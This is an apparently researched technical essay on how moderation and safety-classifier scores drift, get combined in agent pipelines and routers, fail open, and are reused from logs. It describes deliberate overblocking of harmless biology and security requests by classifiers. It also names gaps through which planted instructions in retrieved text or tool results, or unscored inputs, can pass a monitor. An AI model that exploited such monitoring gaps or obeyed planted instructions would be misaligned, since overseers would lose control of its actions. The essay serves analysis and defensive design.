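Research papers had the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, came out a few months before the rescoring. Its developers compared it with rival methods using the rivals' scores from a 2021 paper. Rescoring the same text lowered UDDIA's worst-case toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts) from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than it had in the published comparison.

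Rescoring only part of the data creates a new error. Many researchers score a model's continuations with the current version of Perspective but still use the 2020 labels to decide which prompts are toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when the prompts are rescored too. This is probably because the "toxic" group still includes prompts, such as the one about arthropods, that seldom lead to toxic text.

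### Version pinning and change logs

Developers can protect themselves by pinning a version, or requesting a fixed version of the model by name. Perspective didn't offer this. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group, but said that it could not notify users of every update and that scores might change unannounced. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language made updates necessary, but they object that users could neither choose a version nor read a record of what had changed.

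OpenAI has given developers two different messages about updates. Its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which announced the current model, promised scores that would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". A companion post on its developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, explained that the scores were now calibrated, so "thresholds you set with a previous model should work very similarly". But OpenAI's current guide warns, as mentioned earlier, that rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

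If an old and a new model are both calibrated on a platform's own traffic, a score of 0.2 means the same probability of harm in both, so a threshold chosen by weighing missed harmful requests against wrongly flagged harmless ones remains right. The two models can still flag very different requests. When 2% of requests are harmful, a model that scores every request 0.02 is calibrated, and so is one that scores harmful requests 1 and all others 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the first flags nothing and the second flags every harmful request.

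Developers also can't easily check the calibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That metric measures how well the scores rank content, and the document has no figures on calibration.

The 2024 upgrade changed some scores a lot. Below the forum post, a developer listed the old and new models' scores for one input. Harassment rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while graphic violence fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A program with a single threshold of 0.4 for all categories would have flagged the input for both categories before the upgrade, but only for harassment afterwards. One input can't show which model was right, but moving the shared threshold up or down would not have restored the old behaviour.

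OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists a dated version of the model, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", that developers can lock in. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore a little too harsh when they criticise OpenAI for offering a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", behind which the model may change. No other dated version is listed, so "latest" probably still refers to the model from September 2024. OpenAI's *Changelog* also has no entry for an upgrade of this model between late June and late November 2026. The service may therefore have been more stable than the warning suggests. A program that uses "latest" could still miss the next upgrade, because the model field in OpenAI's example response contains only that name and no date.

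Providers also withdraw pinned versions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down its previous moderation model on 27 October 2025, six months after announcing the date. The numbered version "text-moderation-007" and the names "text-moderation-stable" and "text-moderation-latest" stopped working that day. Developers who had pinned the version knew when it would end, but they still had to move to a model with different scores. A developer can switch by changing the model's name in one line of code, but the program then keeps running and applies its old thresholds to the new scores.

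Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has fully checked the new version. They add that someone then has to maintain several versions at once, and that the frozen copy goes out of date. A frozen toxicity model, for example, misses newer slurs.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API* lets callers choose between two text moderation models and defaults to the first, which is the cautious choice. The second adds severity scores for some categories. Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* are less helpful. The latest entry is from August 2023, and no entry mentions the second moderation model. Google gave more useful notice in a 2017 entry, when it warned users that the same request might now get a slightly different sentiment score.

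Users of Microsoft's content filter may have less information about when it changes. *Updates to content filtering* (Donoher, 2025) describes a program that sent workplace-style incident reports to a language model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One prompt, which probably contained descriptions of injuries, set off the self-harm filter about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and filter settings. When Donoher asked for a list of changes to the filter, a volunteer on Microsoft's support forum answered that no public change log existed and that Microsoft could adjust the classifiers without changing the version of the API, the interface that programs call.

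This is one user's report, and it doesn't prove that Microsoft updated the filter. If Microsoft did update it, the change improved this program. But Donoher had been rewriting the prompt and looking at other models to avoid the problem before it disappeared, and worried that another "stealth" change might bring it back.

### The closure of Perspective

The largest change a provider can make is to withdraw the model. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. Jigsaw attributes the decision to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped taking requests for new access or higher quotas after February 2026.

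A comment system that used Perspective has to replace more than its connection to Google's servers. Discourse's plugin, for example, can store scores for old posts as well as apply the two thresholds described earlier. Administrators choose between the standard toxicity model and a severe toxicity model, for which Discourse suggests a threshold as low as 0.7. The severe model is less sensitive to friendly swearing. With the default thresholds, the plugin flags an affectionate sentence containing an obscenity only under the standard model.

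Some vendors offer to make switching easy. Sieve's *Migrate from Google Perspective API* describes a service that accepts requests written for Perspective and returns scores in Perspective's format, so a customer changes only the web address and the access key. The scores keep Perspective's labels but are based on Sieve's own categories.

| Perspective attribute | Sieve category | Sieve's description of the mapping |
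|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxicity | Direct |
| Severe toxicity | Toxicity | Uses a higher threshold |
| Profanity | Toxicity | Part of the toxicity score |
| Identity attack | Hate speech | Also covers hate not based on identity |
| Threat | Violence | Also covers threats to publish someone's private details or send armed police to their home |
| Flirtation | Sexual | Reduced scores |

Three of Perspective's attributes now depend on one category. Suppose a football forum allows swearing but not abuse, so it lets through comments that score high for profanity and low for toxicity. If both fields contain the same number, no comment can meet both conditions. A forum that chose the severe model because it tolerated friendly swearing may also lose that tolerance, because a stricter cut-off on general toxicity doesn't reproduce a model trained on severe cases. Flirtation isn't a weaker form of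 sexually explicit writing, so reducing an explicit comment's score doesn't measure how flirtatious it is.

Even mapping Perspective's toxicity score directly to a replacement's toxicity score does not preserve the meaning of a threshold. Suppose 2% of a forum's comments are toxic. If Perspective's scores are calibrated on data that is half toxic, a threshold of 0.9 suits a forum that considers a miss about five times as bad as a false alarm. If the replacement is calibrated on the forum's real traffic, the same threshold suits the reverse priority, where a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

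Sieve tells customers to verify that the scores are comparable, and says that this first stage of migration takes minutes. That is long enough to check that the connection works, but if 1% of a forum's comments score above its threshold, even 1,000 test comments will include only about ten of them, too few to tell whether the two services flag the same comments.

Similar gaps appear when a company replaces its own product. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* recommends that customers switch to Azure AI Content Safety from the older Content Moderator, which gave yes-or-no classifications for types such as profanity and adult content. The newer service grades the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so a rule that blocked profanity has no direct counterpart in it.

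Discourse points its users to a different kind of replacement, a language model that sorts posts according to a community's own instructions. This can fit a forum better than a general toxicity score, but the forum still depends on an upstream model. When one user reported that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community, the advice was to switch to the current version because 2.0 was several versions behind.

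Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to correct for silent updates by rescoring all old text with the current version of Perspective before comparing results. This is the usual fix, but from January 2027 Perspective's closure will make it impossible. New language models will also have no Perspective scores to compare with those of older models.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Anyone who can obtain the same texts can score them with a replacement model and see which thresholds flag a similar share of them, or how often the two models disagree. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, and some posts may no longer be available on their original platforms. Researchers also can't use it to recover the scores that earlier versions of Perspective would have given. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers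 to use the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions for annotators.

The archive is less useful to a forum, whose comments may be very different from those in research datasets. Until 31 December, the forum can still score a sample of its own comments with Perspective and save the results, so it can later compare any replacement with the system its moderators know.

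## Scores in agent pipelines and routers

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search, email or a payment system. A chatbot may need one safety score for a question and another for its answer, but an agent can need dozens for a single task. The software around the agent must combine the scores, handle missing ones and decide what happens next. Mistakes in this software can stop most harmless work or let harmful actions through, even if each score is good.

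### Where an agent system reads scores

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles complaints about late deliveries. A safety check can read the text at five points.

| Point | In the shop's case | What a check there can catch |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message | A request for something harmful |
| Retrieved text | Old emails about the order | Instructions that someone planted for the agent |
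| Tool arguments | The amount and account for a refund | A harmful action before it happens |
| Tool results | The delivery company's answer | Planted instructions or private data |
| Final output | The reply to the customer | Harmful or private text before the customer sees it |

If an agent sends a refund to the wrong account, the error appears only in the tool arguments. The customer's message and the agent's reply can both look harmless, so scoring only those two would not reveal it.

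The software that runs an agent doesn't necessarily check all five points. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop's first agent delegates the refund to a second agent and then writes the reply itself, neither kind of check covers the second agent. Tool checks run only on the tools a developer attached them to. According to OpenAI's TypeScript documentation, they don't apply to handoffs between agents or to built-in tools that control a computer or run commands. OpenAI advises developers to put a check next to any tool that has side effects.

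When a developer requests scores from OpenAI's moderation service together with a generated answer, the scores cover tool arguments and tool results, but not the names, descriptions or schemas of the tools (a schema defines the format of a tool's data). The agent reads the descriptions too, so a low score is no evidence that they are safe.

These scores also arrive only after the model has finished its answer. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer worried that the option would create "false confidence". A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, confirmed that the scores don't prevent the model from processing the input. An agent's software therefore has to hold back any tool call in the answer until it has read the scores. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes an optional mode with a similar delay, in which text appears immediately and the filter's warning may come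 up to about 1,000 characters later. A chat window can still remove the text then, but a program that acts on text as it arrives may already have taken an action such as paying a refund.

Checking more text also causes problems. Anthropic's Claude help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. In the shop's case, an old email with a question about a pesticide could hold up a refund.

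### Combining scores from many checks

The simplest rule is to stop the agent if any check flags anything. Suppose a task has 20 checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.95^20, or about 36%, of harmless runs pass all 20 checks, and the system stops the other 64%.

If the checks are fully correlated, they all flag the same 5% of harmless runs, so the system stops only 5% of them. But the other 19 checks then add no protection, because they catch exactly what the first one catches.

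If the checks are independent, the rule also stops a larger share of harmless runs as tasks get longer, from 23% of runs with 5 checks to 99.4% of runs with 100.

Precision also falls. In the example with 10,000 requests, a detector that caught 90% of harmful requests and flagged 5% of harmless ones had a precision of 27%. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 agent runs are harmful, that the harm appears in only one of 20 steps, and that a detector with the same error rates checks each step independently. The system stops 192 of the harmful runs, 12 of them only because of a false alarm at another step. It also stops 6,287 of the 9,800 harmless runs, so precision falls to 3%.

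A team could respond by lowering each check's false-alarm rate. For 20 independent checks to stop only 5% of harmless runs, each may wrongly flag just 0.26% of harmless steps. Some detectors can't work at such a low rate. The jailbreak detector in OpenAI's guardrail library, for example, caught nothing at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the checks are correlated, a 0.26% limit is stricter than necessary, and the checks miss harmful steps they would have caught under a looser limit.

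Checks on an agent are often correlated because they read the same text repeatedly. Anthropic warns that users who return to their original model after an automatic switch may trigger the same safeguards again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. A guard that reads an agent's whole history at every step may likewise flag the same sentence 20 times.

The surest way to find the combined effect is to run complete harmless tasks and count how many would still finish. Xiao did this for DonkeyRail, the detector that looks for text copied between emails. If the system used only this check and blocked every reply that scored above the default threshold, the number of harmless tasks completed out of 192 would fall from 122 to 90 with GPT-6 Luna and from 188 to 93 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

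Other systems combine the scores into one number before applying a threshold. The table compares four rules on three runs of 20 steps, where each score is supposed to be the probability that its step is harmful.

| Rule | Assumption | All steps 0.02 | One step 0.99, the rest 0.02 | All steps 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | The worst step represents the whole run | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Mean | Safe steps make up for a dangerous one | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
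| Product, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… | Scores are calibrated and steps are independent | 0.33 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| All must score below 0.5 | Each step can be judged alone | Pass | Stop | Pass |

Averaging step scores is the most dangerous rule for deciding whether to stop an agent. If one step is almost certainly harmful and the other 19 look safe, the combined score is 0.07, and the agent could lower it further by taking additional harmless steps.

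The product rule calculates the probability that a whole run is harmless by multiplying the probabilities that each step is harmless. It works only if the scores are calibrated for single steps. If each run has 20 steps and 2% of runs contain one harmful step, only 0.1% of steps are harmful. A guard that scores every ordinary step at 0.02, because 2% of runs are harmful, overstates the risk of each step by a factor of 20. The product rule then gives an ordinary run a 33% risk of harm.

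Independence matters just as much. Suppose each score is 0.40 because the guard can't determine whether the customer is entitled to a refund. The 20 scores reflect the same uncertainty, so the risk for the run is still 40%. The product rule counts that uncertainty 20 times and puts the risk above 99%.

The highest of several scores tends to rise with the number of items scored, even if all of them are harmless. DonkeyRail takes the highest value of each of its three overlap measures across ten retrieved emails. If a harmless reply had a 1% chance of a high overlap with any one email, independently of the others, it would have a 10% chance with ten emails and a 39% chance with 50. A threshold that suits a small mailbox would be too low for a large one. Xiao also points out that the three highest values can come from different emails. The combined score then doesn't measure the reply's similarity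 to any single email.

Some decisions depend on information that none of the scores contain. Xiao shows that two runs with identical visible text can require different decisions, because one user authorised the copying and the other didn't. DonkeyRail reads only the emails and the reply, so no combination of its measures can reveal what the user permitted.

### When a missing score counts as safe

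OpenAI's moderation service supports images in only 6 of its 13 categories. For the other seven, which include hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, an image sent without text gets a score of 0. A photo of a poster with a racist slogan would score 0 for hate, and a program that blocks scores above 0.5 would let it through. The program can't distinguish this 0 from a real measurement that found no hate.

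In OpenAI's sample response for the war film, a separate field lists the types of input behind each score, and the list is empty for all seven categories that the service doesn't support for images. An empty list is a better sign of an unsupported category than a score of exactly 0, because threatening harassment is unsupported but has a score of 0.002. A wrapper that passes on only the scores drops this field.

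Unsupported categories also distort averages. The war film's 13 scores average 0.10, while the scores for the six categories the service can measure on images average 0.21.

Failed checks cause similar errors. If a moderation step fails when a developer requests scores with a generated answer, OpenAI returns an error object in place of the scores. Most of OpenAI's code samples for this feature test for the error and stop the program. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide to using OpenAI's standalone moderation service with NeMo Guardrails, has samples that use 0 when the violence score is missing and treat a missing flag as false. Programmers often use such defaults to prevent crashes. If the same code received an error object, it would find neither a flag nor a score and would allow the request.

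One of NVIDIA's samples also checks only three of the 13 category scores, those for harassment, hate and violence. A request could score 0.99 for self-harm instructions and still pass. NVIDIA offers the sample as a starting point for developers. Its simplest configuration avoids this gap by using OpenAI's overall flag.

Microsoft's content filter can fail even less visibly. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns status code 200, which normally means success. The response ends with the same "stop" or "length" marker as one that passed the filter. Only an error message inside the filter results shows that the text is unfiltered, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it.

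| What happened | What the program receives | What careless code concludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service doesn't support the category for images | A score of 0 or close to it | The image contains no hate |
| OpenAI's moderation step failed | An error object | Nothing was flagged |
| Microsoft's filter was down | A normal response with an error inside | The text passed the filter |
| Perspective took over 300 milliseconds to answer Coral's plugin | A comment without a score | The comment isn't toxic |
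| A tool description contained harmful text | Scores for other parts of the request | The whole request is safe |

Suppose the detector in the 10,000-request example is down for two hours of a day with steady traffic, and the software lets unchecked requests through. About 833 requests get no check, including 17 harmful ones. The detector flags 614 requests instead of 670, so the day looks slightly safer than usual on a dashboard that shows only flags, even though the share of harmful requests caught has fallen from 90% to 82.5%.

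A system fails open if it lets items through when a check doesn't work, and fails closed if it holds them back. The cost rule for thresholds helps with this choice too. An unchecked request has a probability of harm equal to the prevalence, here 2%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should hold requests whose probability of harm is above 4.8%, so it can let this one through. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the system should hold the request.

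This explains why failing open can be reasonable for a comment section but not for an agent that can attack computer systems. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. But the calculation assumes failures are random. If long requests time out more often and are more often harmful, unchecked requests carry more than a 2% risk. Under either policy, the software has to record the score as missing, because a stored 0 would be read as no risk.

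### How a first filter changes the traffic for the second

A router uses a score to decide what to do with a request, such as send it to another model or a human reviewer, or refuse it. Speed and cost are common reasons for placing a small classifier first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) estimates that specialised classifiers can decide in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision.

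The first filter splits the traffic into two streams with very different shares of harmful requests. In the 10,000-request example, 27% of the 670 flagged requests are harmful, compared with 0.2% (20 requests) of the 9,330 that pass. A second model calibrated on the original traffic, where 2% of requests were harmful, will be miscalibrated on both streams.

The error rates of the first detector give the size of the correction. A flag is 18 times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of harm by 18. A pass multiplies the odds by 10/95, or about 0.105. If the two models make independent mistakes, the second model's scores correspond to these probabilities:

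| Second model's score | Probability of harm in the flagged stream | Probability of harm in the passed stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 0.90 | 99.4% | 49% |

A team that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm would normally set the second model's threshold at 0.048. On the flagged stream, the right threshold is only 0.003, because the first model's flag already supplies most of the evidence. If the team keeps 0.048, it will release requests that are up to 47% likely to be harmful. On the passed stream, the right threshold is 0.32, and keeping 0.048 would flag many requests with a risk as low as 0.5%.

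The correction can also go too far. Harmless chemistry questions that name a dangerous compound, for example, may mislead both models. In the extreme case, the second model gives all 670 flagged requests a score of 0.90. The table would put their risk at 99.4%, but it is still 27%, because the second score adds no information to the first. A team can't know where its own models fall between these extremes without labelling a sample from each stream.

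If the two models do make independent mistakes, a second check on the flagged requests greatly improves precision. Suppose the second model also has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the system blocks only requests that both models flag. It then blocks 162 harmful requests and about 25 harmless ones, so precision rises from 27% to 87%. However, the system now catches 81% of harmful requests instead of 90%. The second model can't recover the 20 harmful requests that the first one passed, because it checks only flagged requests.

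According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic uses a probe in Claude Opus 5 that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second stage. Many false alarms at the first stage are acceptable if the second stage reliably clears them, but the first stage has to catch almost everything harmful.

Rerouting a request is milder than refusing it, so it justifies a lower threshold. Suppose missing a harmful request is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and sending a harmless request to a slightly weaker model is only a tenth as bad as refusing it. Missing a harmful request is then 200 times as bad as rerouting a harmless one, and the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. This assumes that rerouting protects as well as refusing, which is true only if the weaker model can't or won't help with the harmful request.

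### How AI companies route requests

OpenAI began with conversations about emotional distress. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Reece, 2025). Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router chose a model separately for each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

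The news site The Decoder noticed that the second description was much broader than the first. People discuss emotional topics far more often than they show acute distress, so the second description covers many more conversations. It also changes what counts as a false alarm. Flagging a message about missing a dead pet is a mistake if the router is meant to detect acute distress, but correct if it is meant to detect emotional topics.

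Many users objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints from paying customers who lost access to their preferred model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. In a forum post, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that they couldn't keep a chat on GPT-4o and that the replacement was more limited and disrupted ongoing work. A public question session that OpenAI later held drew more than 1,200 comments, and The Decoder reported that the biggest issue was rerouting without consent, often after seemingly minor triggers.

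These complaints show that the router bothered some people, but they aren't enough to estimate its false-alarm rate. People who received a better answer had little reason to post, and people who never noticed a switch couldn't report it. Neither the announcement nor Turley's statement, as quoted, includes an error rate.

OpenAI's help page says that some versions of GPT-5.6 can run an additional automated check on requests about cybersecurity or biology, which slows the answer. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI says that this control never switches models without telling the user, and that a notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke its rules.

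If an account has recently made many requests that look risky, all its requests may temporarily get the additional check, whatever the topic. This combines scores across days of use and can penalise people for asking a lot of questions. If 5% of harmless security questions trigger a flag, a professional who asks 200 a week will get about ten flags, while a student who asks four will probably get none. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags trigger the measure. It offers approved professionals a separate route to reduce such friction.

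When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. The same reasoning justifies a lower threshold for rerouting than for blocking.

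The 5% is a share of sessions, and it includes correct detections as well as false alarms. If a session contained 20 independent checks, a flag rate of only about 0.26% per check would produce that figure. The 5% is also an average across users whose rates differ widely. A biologist might see a switch in nearly every session, and a novelist might never see one.

If only one session in 1,000 is malicious, a trigger rate of 5% means that at least 98% of the affected sessions are harmless. Anthropic deliberately accepted this kind of result. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though Anthropic knows they are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and added a cybersecurity classifier that flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

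In biology, such a margin affected many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its tests the number of biology requests sent to another model fell by about 85%. Requests that are no longer rerouted include everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

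The 85% is strong evidence that the first classifier was far too broad for ordinary users, but it doesn't measure how well the new one detects harm. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no detection rate. What counts as a false positive also depends on the policy, because Anthropic defines one as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope. That scope includes much of virology and drug design, so sending a legitimate virologist's request to a weaker model may not count as a false positive.

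The classifier's decision also affects the bill. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before the model produced any output. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, it now charges for such requests in biology, distillation (training one model on another's answers) and the development of advanced AI models. Anthropic says it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but its help page doesn't state the rates. A biologist who triggers a false alarm can therefore receive a weaker answer and also pay for the blocked request.

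Anthropic's most serious dispute over routing was about a hidden safeguard. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the company apologised for changing Fable 5's answers without notice when it suspected distillation. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations of the model. Anthropic agreed to send suspect requests visibly to Opus 4.8. A visible safeguard may be easier to probe, though, and may produce more false alarms while the classifiers improve.

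### When other software doesn't notice the switch

A visible notice helps a person in a chat window, but a program detects only what its developers wrote it to check. Customers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to turn on rerouting themselves. If they don't, a blocked request returns status code 200 and a field that gives the stop reason as "refusal". A program that checks only the status code treats the refusal as a successful answer. It would likewise treat text as filtered when Microsoft's filter had failed to check it.

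*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the details of a refusal, including its category, can be missing. Developers should therefore base decisions on the reason for stopping and treat a refusal without details as a general one. They also have to turn on rerouting to another model for every request. A retry button or tool call often builds its own request, and if that request leaves out the setting, the user gets a refusal instead of the other model's answer.

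In a system with several agents, only the agent that received the refusal switches models. Suppose one agent researches a disease, a second writes code to analyse the data and a third writes the report. If the classifier flags the first agent's work, Opus does the research while Fable writes the code and the report. The final report may look like one model's work, although the research, its weakest part, came from Opus.

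Usage statistics can go wrong in the same way. Bricken and colleagues warn that records based on the requested model will be incorrect whenever rerouting occurs. Counting switch markers can also undercount Opus's answers, because later turns can go directly to Opus without a new marker. If a switch happens at the third of 20 turns and Opus answers the rest, the log contains one marker but 18 answers from Opus. A separate usage record lists the model that served each turn.

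This matters most when someone tests the model. Suppose Fable would answer 90% of a set of biology questions correctly and Opus 60%, and the classifier reroutes nine in ten questions to Opus. The test gives "Fable" a score of 63%, which is much closer to Opus's score than to Fable's. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, can retry a declined request on another Claude model and records which model produced each answer, so an evaluator can report the two models' results separately.

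## Scores kept in logs and reused for training and evaluation

A forum needs a toxicity score for about a second, while it decides whether to publish a comment. But the score often stays in a database for years, and people who weren't involved in that decision use it to study trends, build training data or test new models. To use it properly, they need to know which model produced it and under what conditions.

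### What a log entry keeps

A typical log entry has a name, a number and a time, such as "toxicity, 0.82, 14 March 2025". It usually leaves out the version of the model that produced the score, the wording of any prompt, the population used to calibrate the score and the threshold in use that day. Without the threshold, an analyst can't tell whether the forum published the comment.

Even careful researchers can't always record which version of a model produced a score. When Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective's scores between May and August 2026, the results didn't include a version number, so they saved the time of each query instead. That time identifies the version only if you know when the model changed, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update.

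OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that programs send to monitoring tools. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a format for recording the result of an evaluation, such as a safety score.

| Information | Field in the evaluation record |
|---|---|
| What the score measures | Name (the only field that is always required) |
| The score | Score value |
| The verdict, such as "pass" or "fail" | Label |
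| The evaluator's reasons | Explanation |
| The response that received the score | Response identifier |
| A failed check | Error type |
| The model that produced the score, and its version | None |
| The prompt given to that model | None |
| The threshold | None |
| The population on which the score is calibrated | None |

The same conventions have fields for the exact model that wrote the response, such as "gpt-4-0613", and for its randomness setting and random seed. They have no field for the model that scored the response, or for the prompt a guard model was given. The prompt matters, since Weng and colleagues found that rewording the question could easily move a score by 0.2.

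OpenTelemetry warns that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. The label shows which meaning applies, but a label of "fail" doesn't show whether the threshold was 0.5 or 0.9. A program can also use the error field to log a check that didn't complete as an error instead of a score of 0.

Teams can add their own fields for the rest, and the standard may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* registry page lists the same name, score, label and explanation fields, but marks them as moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that this repository was still in development on 21 August and had no official release.

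Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has fields for a policy's name and version, as well as a risk category, severity and score. Of these, only the category and severity are required, and there is no field for a threshold. A Microsoft code sample logs a hate speech finding with high severity and a score of 0.95, followed by a decision to block, but omits the policy version. The sample names Azure Content Safety as the guard, but that service grades severity as 0, 2, 4 or 6. The 0.95 is only an illustration, but an analyst who found it in a real log would have to guess whether it was a probability, a rescaled grade or something else.

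Storing the threshold isn't difficult. The log format for Director, a guard from the small project Anulum, has separate fields for the score and the threshold.

### Pooling scores that aren't comparable

An analyst who finds several years of scores in one column will probably average them or count how many are high. Often the people who maintain the scores don't know the analyst is using them, so nobody tells the analyst that the scores came from two different models.

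For example, a company might replace a strict moderation model with a lenient one around the time it replaces its chatbot, and both moderation models might write their flags to a column called "toxicity".

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by the strict model | 90 of 900 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Answers flagged by the lenient model | 2 of 100 (2%) | 27 of 900 (3%) |
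| All flagged answers | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |

Each moderation model flags the new chatbot more often than the old one, but in the pooled log the new chatbot looks less than half as toxic. Recording which moderation model produced each flag would let the analyst separate the two models' results. No statistical method can recover that information from the totals.

Real classifiers can differ by as much as the two in this example. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) ran three toxicity classifiers on the same sentences from web pages. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, an open-source tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier that had helped filter the Dolma training corpus flagged 2,649. A company that switched from Perspective to the Dolma classifier could therefore see its measured toxicity rise almost sixfold with no change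 in the text.

The classifiers disagreed about which sentences were toxic, as well as how many. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Adjusting the thresholds might bring the totals closer without resolving this disagreement.

Guard models differ in the kinds of harm they flag. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guards on 257,210 web sentences that had passed four training-data filters. Of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts, 69% concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the way the text represented people. A chart of "unsafe" text that switched from Llama Guard to MD-Judge would keep the same label but go from counting mostly intellectual property and privacy problems to counting mostly offensive text.

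The third guard, Qwen3Guard, can also return the label "controversial". Stranisci and colleagues counted this as unsafe in their yes-or-no comparisons and separately reported results with all three labels. A company that logs only yes or no also has to decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe, and later analysts can't undo that decision.

### From a log to a training set

Stored scores are tempting as training data because human labels are slow and expensive. A score can enter the development of a new model at four points:

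1. A developer removes every web page that scores above a threshold and trains a language model on the rest.
2. A researcher turns stored scores into labels, so that everything above 0.7, for example, becomes "toxic".
3. Someone trains a new classifier on those labels.
4. The model that produced the original scores grades the language model, the new classifier or both.

Turning scores into labels hides how uncertain they were, just as a yes-or-no flag does. If the cutoff is 0.7, a comment that scores 0.71 gets the same "toxic" label as one that scores 0.99, and a classifier trained on those labels learns from both as if a person had confirmed each one. Developers lose similar information when they use a fixed reward cutoff to sort good responses from bad.

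Researchers who work with RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset that Pozzobon and colleagues rescored, usually use Perspective in two of these roles, to label the prompts and to score language models' continuations.

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research papers to find out how common such uses are. They found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and assigned each to one category.

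| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in research on detecting toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

Many of the 83 baseline papers aren't independent tests of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a benchmark's labels measure toxicity, they usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Good agreement with those labels shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but it can't show that the scheme captures toxicity.

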